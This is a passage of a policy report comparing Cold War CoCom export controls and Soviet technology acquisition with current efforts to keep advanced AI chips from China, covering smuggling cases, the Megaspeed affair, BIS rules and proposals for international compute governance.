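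People who worry about AI itself, not just about China having it, want a system that would restrain every developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met an agreed standard. Certified countries would not export AI chips to uncertified countries or import goods made with those countries' AI. This resembles the NSG's bargain, except that the exporters would have to meet the standard themselves.

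Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check large AI training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory, and developers would keep a full account of each large run. Inspectors would then test whether the records from a random sample of chips matched the account. The sample could be small. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, because they cannot sample chips they don't know exist.

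The most ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above a certain size in every country, including the United States and China, and would move most AI chips into monitored data centres.

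All three would need much more than export control. An export licence has no effect on an American company that buys American-designed chips for a data centre in Texas, so the supplier countries would have to pass laws binding their own developers. Someone would have to create the inspectorate and find the millions of chips that companies already own. China would have to take part, since it makes its own chips. Governments would also have to agree on what to forbid. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives, which everyone can recognise, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better methods keep allowing smaller runs to produce more capable models.

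In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply anyone, American or Chinese, who would not accept inspection. They control more of the chip supply than any country ever did of the reactor supply, and they are not home to the leading AI developers. But the Dutch company ASML depends on American parts and Taiwan depends on American military support, so neither country could realistically do this against Washington's wishes. A chip regime that bound all developers would therefore need the United States to agree to limits on its own companies, whereas the NSG's strongest members never had to accept the inspections they demanded from others.

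## How controlled technology reached the Soviet bloc

CoCom's vetoes and sale conditions affected only buyers who asked for permission. Soviet ministries also acquired Western goods and documents without any Western government's approval. Most of the public evidence comes from court cases, American officials who wanted stricter controls, and a KGB officer who passed thousands of documents to France.

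### Five ways to get Western technology

Ordinary trade was probably the largest channel by value. The Soviet Union bought about $50 billion of Western machinery and equipment between 1970 and 1984, according to *Technology for Peace* (1984), an article by CIA director William Casey. Some of these purchases helped the Soviet army. The Kama River factory, which had bought an IBM computer under licence, built trucks that the army used to invade Afghanistan. Soviet officials also read what the West published. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 Western documents they collected each year were unclassified, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

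Spies obtained much of the rest through theft, which export licensing does not prevent. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, photographed secret reports for a Polish agent who was his neighbour and tennis partner. He earned $110,000 over three years and received an eight-year prison sentence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). Nobody had reviewed his security clearance in 28 years.

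Other goods left the West with export papers that named a false end user. In June 1981, customs agents learned that microwave receivers declared for Yugoslavia's defence ministry had gone directly to a trade organisation in Moscow. The web page *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)* reprints this finding from Senate hearings.

Exporters could also ship through a third country. Between 1979 and 1982, Frank Bazzare sold an Austrian firm microcircuits for radar, cruise missiles and antisubmarine warfare, and the firm resold them to East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union. Zagaris (1985) reports in *Court Reduces Sentence for Violating Export Administration Act* that an American judge cut Bazzare's prison sentence from five years to one, with a $110,000 fine and community service.

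Finally, firms in CoCom countries sometimes sold embargoed goods directly to Moscow, as Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg did in the 1980s.

Western intelligence officials thought espionage helped the Soviet military most, followed by diversion and then uncontrolled technology. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of an American study of export controls, reports this ranking and points out that export controls do not solve the problem of espionage.

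### How Moscow placed its orders

The Soviet Union ran its collection of Western technology much like a purchasing department. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes the main steps:

1. A weapons designer in one of 12 industrial ministries asked for a Western document or product, sometimes naming the company or person who had it.
2. The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, turned these requests into a list with priorities and spending limits. It had a fund of about half a billion rubles a year, which American analysts valued at $1.4 billion.
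3. The VPK assigned each request to one or more collectors. They included the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, scientific bodies and the East European intelligence services.
4. The ministries assessed what they received, and the VPK reported to the country's leaders each year on the requests met and the rubles saved.

In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet electronics industry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB were assigned to get it. They succeeded, and Soviet engineers copied the machine's design, which saved several hundred man-years of work.

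The VPK mostly wanted single items to study or copy. A separate programme under the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories. In one year in the early 1970s it illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating silicon. Over about a decade the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of them not subject to export controls.

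Western traders did much of the bulk buying for a fee or commission. They often signed contracts in Moscow, and the Soviet side paid by letter of credit. The traders set up front companies and arranged the shipping, so Soviet officials ran little risk of arrest.

### The Farewell documents

In the 1970s a few American officials suspected an organised Soviet campaign but could not persuade the intelligence agencies to look for one. One of them, Gus Weiss, then a White House economic official, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that colleagues answered with phrases such as "no evidence" and "not usual Soviet practice".

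The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whose job was to evaluate stolen technology. He volunteered to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

The documents described Directorate T, which the KGB had set up in 1970 to collect scientific and technical secrets, and its field officers, known as Line X. They identified more than 200 of these officers and included over 100 leads on the officers' recruits.

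Line X had made good use of détente. In one Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. On another occasion, leading Soviet computer and electronics specialists got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip. The request was legal and left the Defense Department no time to object.

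Vetrov's papers also listed what Line X had not yet obtained. Weiss proposed supplying some of these items with hidden faults, and the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon did so. He writes that the KGB never detected the operation, but he is not a neutral judge because the idea was his. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which wrecked Line X in Europe. By then the KGB had arrested Vetrov for stabbing a colleague to death. It discovered his spying during the investigation, and he was executed in 1983.

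### How good are the American estimates?

Several of the figures that American officials published are close to 70 or 75%, but they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Share of the technology most vital to Soviet weapons that intelligence services obtained, late 1970s | About 70% |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Share of all fully met VPK requests that intelligence services met | 60–70% |
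| Office of the Secretary of Defense | The same share for the requests that mattered most to Soviet military research | About 90% |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Share of the most significant acquisitions that were probably under some Western control | About 76% |
| Weiss | Share of its own requests that Line X met | Two-thirds to three-quarters |

Soviet officials decided which acquisitions were significant, and they had careers to protect. The National Academies warn that the Farewell papers may inflate the successes they report. The Americans who published the figures also had a motive to exaggerate, since Casey was arguing for stricter enforcement and the Defense Department wanted strict controls on equipment for making and testing chips. These estimates also don't independently confirm one another, because the 1985 report drew on the Farewell papers.

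Both the CIA and the Defense Department counted about 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversion. The true number was probably higher, because the count includes only firms that Western governments had identified. But the count doesn't measure how much these firms shipped, and some may have handled only a few deals.

The estimates still support the rough conclusion that the intelligence services obtained most of what Soviet weapons designers valued, and that better export licensing would have stopped only part of it.

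### Bruchhausen's California companies

In October 1974 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, set up four companies at the same address in southern California. The main one, California Technology Corporation (CTC), later used 18 other names. *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1982) describes the case in detail.

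Bruchhausen's associates Anatoli Maluta and Sabina Tittel ran CTC's purchasing. Between 1977 and 1980 they bought more than $10.5 million of electronic equipment and sent over 300 shipments abroad with false declarations and without proper licences. Most of the shipments went to companies in West Germany that Bruchhausen controlled or worked with, and from there to the Soviet bloc.

Lara Baker, a computer scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the invoices. They covered ovens for treating silicon, chip testers, computers, and a plotter accurate enough to draw chip masks. Baker concluded that the Soviet buyers had given CTC a precise list of what they needed to equip a chip factory.

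In 1977 and 1978, the US consulate in Düsseldorf received two anonymous letters warning about the network. The State Department translated them and sent them to the Commerce Department, which did little. Then an American manufacturer reported its own suspicions about CTC. A Commerce agent questioned Maluta, who claimed to know nothing about export controls and cancelled the order. The agent apparently took no further action.

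After a second manufacturer complained, Commerce gave the case to a more experienced agent, Robert Rice, in early 1980. By March he had enough evidence to take to federal prosecutors in Los Angeles. The Customs Service eventually assigned about 15 agents. They replaced the contents of one shipment to Moscow with sand, and Customs paid for the crates and air freight because Commerce would not.

The subcommittee's staff wanted to move enforcement from Commerce to Customs, so they probably described Commerce at its worst. But Commerce clearly had too few people. It had five or six cargo inspectors for the whole country, five of them at one New York airport. In 1981 it reviewed about 230,000 of some 9 million export declarations, or 2.6%.

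A court convicted Maluta and Tittel, but Bruchhausen stayed in Europe. Many countries did not extradite people for export offences, which may be why American prosecutors pursued him for wire fraud. In 1987 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him $15,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. He then tried to escape from a Florida prison by helicopter, but failed because the helicopter belonged to the Customs Service. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reports that he received another 30 months for the attempt. An appeals court later reversed the fraud conviction, in an opinion by Judge Canby.

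### The VAX computers

Richard Mueller, another West German, had been supplying the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 firms. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

In 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment, along with related hardware and software. Engineers could use the computers to design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the equipment in the United States. It travelled to South Africa, then West Germany, and then Sweden, the last stop before the Soviet Union.

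West German and Swedish customs officers seized several of the computers and 30 tons of other equipment in late 1983 and early 1984. Casey presented this as a success, but Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the authorities had recovered only seven of 15 containers. The magazine reported in 1984 that Mueller was working from behind the Iron Curtain, and both West Germany and the United States still wanted him in early 1987.

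### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, broke CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the machines' computer controls.

The companies did not use front firms in third countries. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Norwegian paperwork described the machine controls as spare parts for a civilian plant. Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models not on CoCom's lists. The suppliers then updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

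Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a Japanese trading company involved in the sale, reported it to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987, after American pressure and a Norwegian investigation.

American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. This is plausible, because a more precisely shaped propeller creates fewer of the bubbles that make noise when they collapse. It is hard to tell how much the machines contributed, although Galeev and Sastry treat the effect as established. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. The GRU had also obtained a Western sound analyser for the same purpose, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Submarine noise also comes from engines and pumps, which a better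 propeller does not quieten.

The political reaction was much stronger than in the other two cases. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although a Tokyo court only fined Toshiba Machine two million yen and gave two executives suspended sentences. In 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. The parent companies lost American government contracts for the same period, with exceptions, but could still sell to American consumers. The law was therefore narrower than the ban on all Toshiba imports that Galeev and Sastry describe.

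Galeev and Sastry attribute the harsh reaction partly to American fears of Japanese competition. That seems right, since the Bruchhausen and VAX cases also involved important technology but led to no comparable sanctions.

### What exposed diversion

| Operation | Began | What exposed it | When authorities acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruchhausen's exports through CTC | 1977 | Anonymous letters and two suspicious manufacturers | 1980 |
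| Mueller's network | Early 1970s | Customs seizures of the VAX shipment | Late 1983 |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | 1982 | A former trading company employee | 1987 |
| KGB's Directorate T | 1970 | A KGB officer who spied for France | From 1981 |

These operations ran for three to more than ten years before governments took serious action. In the CTC and Toshiba cases, the authorities had a useful tip years before they made much progress. Both times, officials asked the suspect for an explanation and accepted the answer too easily.

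Customs officers had difficulty detecting diversion on their own. They could check only a small part of the trade, and recognising a mislabelled chip tester takes technical training. They were also reluctant to open sealed goods in transit without strong evidence of a crime. The National Academies therefore thought that cooperation with companies might be the best way to reduce diversion, because a manufacturer can often tell when a new customer's order makes no sense. The Academies found that governments had generally made little effort to ask companies for such information.

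The cases that came to light may not be typical, since the most careful smugglers were the least likely to appear in court records.

### What the Soviet Union wasted

Soviet organisations often competed for the same Western goods. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines, and rival buyers bid up the price.

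The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) was supposed to prevent buyers from competing with each other, and sometimes it did. One request from the 1970s, for a cruise missile's computer memory, covered the needs of three ministries. But the bulk-buying programme was run separately and sometimes sought the same products, so competition was probably worse among civilian buyers than among weapons designers.

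Soviet military research also used only about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware that collectors brought home each year, and about a fifth of the 100,000 documents. Some of the rest may have helped civilian industry. But secrecy often kept Soviet institutes from knowing what others had learned, so they repeated each other's work.

Even a useful sample could be hard to copy. Soviet engineers did reproduce Intel's 8080A processor, keeping part of its product number, but making dense chips in large quantities depends on skills that engineers can't learn by examining a finished one. The National Academies noted that American companies needed considerable time to duplicate their own products in a foreign factory, even with all the plans and equipment. Soviet factories that relied on copying were usually working with designs that Western companies had already replaced with newer ones.

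## How AI chips reach Chinese users despite the controls

Chinese buyers get restricted AI chips in some of the ways that Soviet ministries got VAX computers, including false declarations and trading firms in third countries. They have also bought chips through subsidiaries outside China and rented computing power in foreign data centres, two routes that American rules long left unclear or open. Another route begins before the chips are made, when a customer orders them from a foundry for someone else.

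| Route | Who breaks American rules | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling finished chips | The seller or a middleman who ships without a licence | Customs checks, tracking by manufacturers, location verification |
| Shell companies | A buyer who hides its owner or the destination | Ownership checks and visits to data centres |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | A seller without a licence, though many apparently thought they needed none | A licence rule based on where the parent company is |
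| Renting computing power abroad | Nobody, until November 2026 | Conditions on the chips that a data centre buys |
| Chips made for a hidden customer | A customer who deceives the foundry | Checks by foundries on who designed a chip and for whom |

More customs officers would help with the first two routes but do nothing about renting.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips, so they worked from reported deals and other signs of the trade. Their estimate relies heavily on judgement, because finding one large deal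 doesn't show how many others there were.

The importance of these numbers depends on how much computing power China got in other ways:

smuggled share = smuggled ÷ (smuggled + legal imports + Chinese-made)

Take the H100 as the unit and suppose that every smuggled chip was an H100. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s in 2024. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so those sales equal 150,000 H100s. Suppose that Chinese-made chips added another 150,000, a round figure chosen only for illustration. The shares of China's new AI computing power for 2024 would then be:

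| Estimate | Smuggled chips | Legal and Chinese-made, in H100s | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 300,000 | 3% |
| Middle | 140,000 | 300,000 | 32% |
| High | 300,000 | 300,000 | 50% |

The middle result of 32% would fall to 23% if half of the smuggled chips were older A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power, or to 19% if Chinese factories made three times as much as assumed. Smuggled chips would also be a smaller share of all the computing power China owned, since its companies had bought many chips legally in earlier years.

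Smuggled chips would make up a larger share of the computing power suited to training than of the total, because the H20 is much better at running models than at training them. Smuggling was among China's main sources of good training chips under the middle estimate, but hardly mattered under the low one.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

American court cases show that some large operations existed. The Justice Department announced four of the main ones between August 2025 and March 2026:

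| Announced | Court | Accusation | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Two people shipped H100s and other Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia | Charges |
| November 2025 | Florida | Four people sent 400 A100s to China and tried to send H100s and H200s, using Malaysia and Thailand | Charges |
| December 2025 | Texas | A company and its owner exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | Guilty pleas |
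| March 2026 | New York | Three people connected with the server maker Supermicro arranged sales of about $2.5 billion to a Southeast Asian company, which sent many of the servers on to China | Charges |

The New York case is by far the largest. Prosecutors, who did not charge Supermicro itself, alleged that servers worth about half a billion dollars went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its part of the server, that is more than 12,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one group moved more chips in those weeks than the low estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The two figures cover different years, but this makes the low estimate hard to believe for 2025.

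The other cases are small compared with the estimates. At the same assumed price, the Texas case involved about 4,000 chips, or 3% of the middle annual estimate. Either the authorities catch a small part of the trade or the middle estimate is too high, and there is no way to tell which from the cases alone.

Singapore has also brought charges, but under its own laws. Its government "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But it can act if someone lies to a supplier, because that is fraud in Singapore. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with making false representations when they bought servers. They charged a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies that July, by which time the authorities had seized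 or frozen more than S$56 million of assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). In November they charged a fifth person and two more companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

Fraud law is useful to the United States here, but if the supplier knows where the servers are going and sells them anyway, nobody has deceived it, and Singapore may have no case.

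### The Megaspeed affair

It can be hard to prove who controls a buyer, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company and Nvidia customer, shows. It started in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le. By November 2023 the records no longer listed her as a director, and an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, James Tan, held her shares. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024. These facts come from public records summarised in the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

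The American and Singaporean governments have confirmed some of what followed. The US Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in 2025. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company together the next month, and investigators interviewed Alice Huang.

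In February 2025, without a foreign request, Singapore had begun investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. The police temporarily held her passport. They suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role but found too little evidence to charge her. Singapore has barred her from returning.

The main accusation, that Megaspeed sent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies in breach of American controls, remains unproven. In December 2025 the company said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and it now says that it runs a lawful business and cooperated with BIS inspections. There is also a dispute over who ran the company after 2023. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller, quoted an employee as saying that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss". Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Culper had a motive to publish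 damaging claims. But the Singaporean government also identified Huang as chief executive and one of the company's controllers in its account of the investigation, and Megaspeed itself says she left in August 2025. The change in the 2023 records therefore did not end her involvement.

The claim that she was a Chinese spy is weaker. The New York Times reported that some American officials believed it, but Beijing rejected it, and the attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day, after reports of a romantic relationship with her. Those reports may explain the public attention, but they aren't evidence that anyone diverted chips.

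The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The blacklisting came about two years after the American investigation began and some 17 months after the joint inspection. Blacklisting requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's investigation would continue.

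Singapore and the United States each had evidence the other needed. Singapore asked Washington for information about Supermicro in 2025 but had received only limited help by November 2026, when Megaspeed and six people were still under investigation (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). Washington has little reason to complain that Singapore is slow if it is withholding information about the supplier, although it may have wanted to protect its own criminal case.

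### Subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and buy chips openly in the subsidiary's name. BIS closed this route on paper in November 2023 by requiring a licence for sales to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

The later confusion arose because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the best chips into a new section of the regulations in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. A seller could reasonably wonder whether the old requirement would still be enforced.

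The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered just over a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. The guidance did not formally change the rules, but in practice it required sellers to stop some shipments they may have believed were legal.

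It is hard to know how many chips Chinese companies obtained through subsidiaries abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports a claim that these subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and suggests that such purchases could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But American and Malaysian companies were also building data centres there, so the rise alone is weak evidence of who owns the chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number unclear, which seems fairer. Sellers could have supplied chips including Nvidia's Blackwell models.

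In the guidance, BIS also told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips already delivered. Switching off working data centres would have hurt Malaysia and other partners, and might have exposed BIS to lawsuits over sales that its own announcement had encouraged. But the guidance also lets Chinese subsidiaries keep using the chips they bought during the year of confusion.

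### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip in Malaysia could still rent one there, because BIS did not treat renting as an export. The interim final rule in force since 19 November therefore controls the chips rather than the rental service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre receiving the chips will provide companies from embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP, directly or through others.

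Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States if they rent enough power to customers headquartered in arms-embargoed nations. This part of the rule covers a Norwegian data centre that rents enough power to a company in Shanghai, but not a Malaysian one that serves only Malaysian companies. Some accounts get this scope wrong, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres located in arms-embargoed nations.

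In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid liability by choosing not to ask. The rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after receiving the chips, its owner must get a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get one, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without a licence may face restrictions on future purchases.

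A data centre can provide about 760 H100s without a licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. Running day and night, 760 H100s would deliver as many chip-hours in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of that size on chips rented from a single data centre, though it would struggle to train one of the much larger models of 2026.

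The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares social media companies and online retailers a lot of licensing, but the same chips can also train a language model. To detect this, a data-centre owner would have to monitor what its customers run, which they usually pay to keep private.

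The rule separately requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the buyer has no connection with China, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

| | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
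|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | More than 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries | Any shipment of covered chips to one of the five countries |
| Where it applies | Anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent |
| Route it addresses | Rented computing power | Smuggling and shell companies |

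The American exemption applies only to the five-country control. An American cloud company in Johor can import chips without a licence, but it needs one if it knows it will rent more than the limit to Chinese customers. The exemption makes sense for preventing diversion, since American companies have more to lose from breaking American law. But it also gives them an advantage over local competitors, which the five governments are unlikely to welcome.

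The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will probably have to defend the rule. Morrison Foerster finds that the rule makes contestable claims about the legality of older arrangements with Chinese customers, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions that Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* would help a company that had relied on them. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is unusual for an export control, and it may mean that the people who must apply the rule had less say in it than usual.

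BIS had already tried a narrower approach for chips sold to China under licence. Its January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales required applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places (Federal Register, 2026). The list helps only if applicants are honest about their customers, and it does not cover sellers who never apply for a licence.

### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

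In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TSMC had been barred from making such chips for Huawei since 2020, and said it had not knowingly done so. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had placed an order with TSMC that matched the Huawei design, but it denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

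Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combines two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips, or 750,000 if a quarter failed during assembly, as Allen estimated. Each chip has about 80% of an H100's computing power on paper, so together they would equal about 600,000 H100s.

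This is more than four times the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. It depends on an unpublished official figure, and Huawei also needed enough high-bandwidth memory to finish the chips. Still, a single deceived supplier may have given China more computing power than all the smuggling in 2024. Customs officers could not have detected the deception, because the paperwork described ordinary chips for a customer allowed to buy them.

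The remedy has to be applied at the foundry. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence otherwise, such as proof that the designer is approved or a trusted packaging company's confirmation of the chip's size. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* judged that this rule and the Diffusion Rule would together close most of the gaps. The foundry rule made it harder to misdescribe a chip, and the Diffusion Rule would have required licences for most buyers outside China, but the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

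According to Tom's Hardware, the analyst Chris McGuire argued that the gap for subsidiaries could also have let a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary order AI chips from the foundry TSMC. The November 2026 rule lets foundries accept fewer kinds of evidence from chip designers that are located, or have a parent company, in places to which AI chips cannot be exported without a licence.

Foundries are a good place for such a check because there are so few of them. TSMC has perhaps a few hundred customers for its advanced processes, and it can ask each one who will use the chip. It also sees a design before anyone else does, but in the Huawei case it either didn't recognise what it was making or noticed too late.

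### BIS has few people for the job

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year and fewer than 600 employees to license and police exports of AI chips and all other American dual-use goods. Congress raised the budget to $235 million in January 2026, which is still about a tenth of what Nvidia earned from China in the quarter to October 2026 and less than a tenth of Megaspeed's assets.

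The shortage is worse abroad. In 2025 the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries named in the November rule. One person could not regularly visit every large data centre in Johor, let alone in four countries. A visit can also confirm only that the chips are there that day. In the New York case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants used dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

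New rules add to BIS's workload by requiring it to process licences for five more countries, review by February the data centres that already serve Chinese customers, and work out which linked sites count as one. Much of the checking therefore falls to Nvidia, the server makers and the data centres, which know their customers better than BIS does but earn money from each sale. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had a "culture of compliance" or had pushed doubtful sales to raise its revenue, and nobody has answered publicly.

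Paying informants may be the cheapest improvement. Insiders and manufacturers who became suspicious exposed most of the Soviet cases, and an employee who has helped unpack illegally exported servers knows more than an inspector who visits once a year. A Senate bill introduced in April 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give informants a share of the fines. This would cost the government little, though BIS would need staff to follow up tips so that they aren't neglected, as letters about Bruchhausen's network were.

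### What is easier and harder to hide than in the Cold War

Controlled goods are easier to hide now than they were under CoCom. Mueller's seven VAX computers and their accessories filled containers, while a server with eight AI chips fits on a pallet, looks like any other server, and can be installed without the maker's engineers. Trade is also far larger, so a shipment of servers from Taiwan to Malaysia attracts less attention than a VAX going from South Africa to Sweden did. Renting chips is even harder to detect, because the equipment never goes anywhere suspicious and the user can be identified only by a name on an account.

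Large quantities of chips are harder to smuggle unnoticed. Soviet designers often wanted a single machine to copy, so one successful shipment could be enough. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so smugglers have to succeed repeatedly or risk a very large order. Satellites and power companies can also detect the large data centre that the chips need, whereas a Soviet ministry could put its computer in a closed city.

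Outsiders can also find out much more than they could in the CoCom era. TechInsights bought a Huawei product and identified the chip's manufacturer from the silicon. Reporters and a short seller traced Megaspeed through public company registers, which showed the little-known firm acquiring almost $3 billion of assets in a year. Investigators could request Nvidia's sales records. Megaspeed's warning signs were probably easier to find than those of the Bruchhausen network, but Washington still took about two years to blacklist the company.

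## Did CoCom slow Soviet computing?

When CoCom began work in 1950, Soviet engineers were about two years behind Western ones in computing. By the mid-1980s they were three to 18 years behind, depending on the component. The embargo probably explains part of this lag, but Soviet planners made choices that would have left the country behind even under free trade, and nobody has cleanly separated the two causes. The evidence doesn't support a single number, but the embargo seems to have set the Soviet Union back a few years in supercomputers and chipmaking, and less in ordinary computers.

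### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, against about 16,000 in the United States, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Between 1955 and 1969 it made about 5,200, and the United States about 90,000. Soviet computers were also harder to use, because workers assembled so much by hand that two machines of the same model sometimes had different circuits, and a program written for one would not run on the other. Yet the value of Soviet output grew by about 21% a year in the late 1960s, slightly faster than American output.

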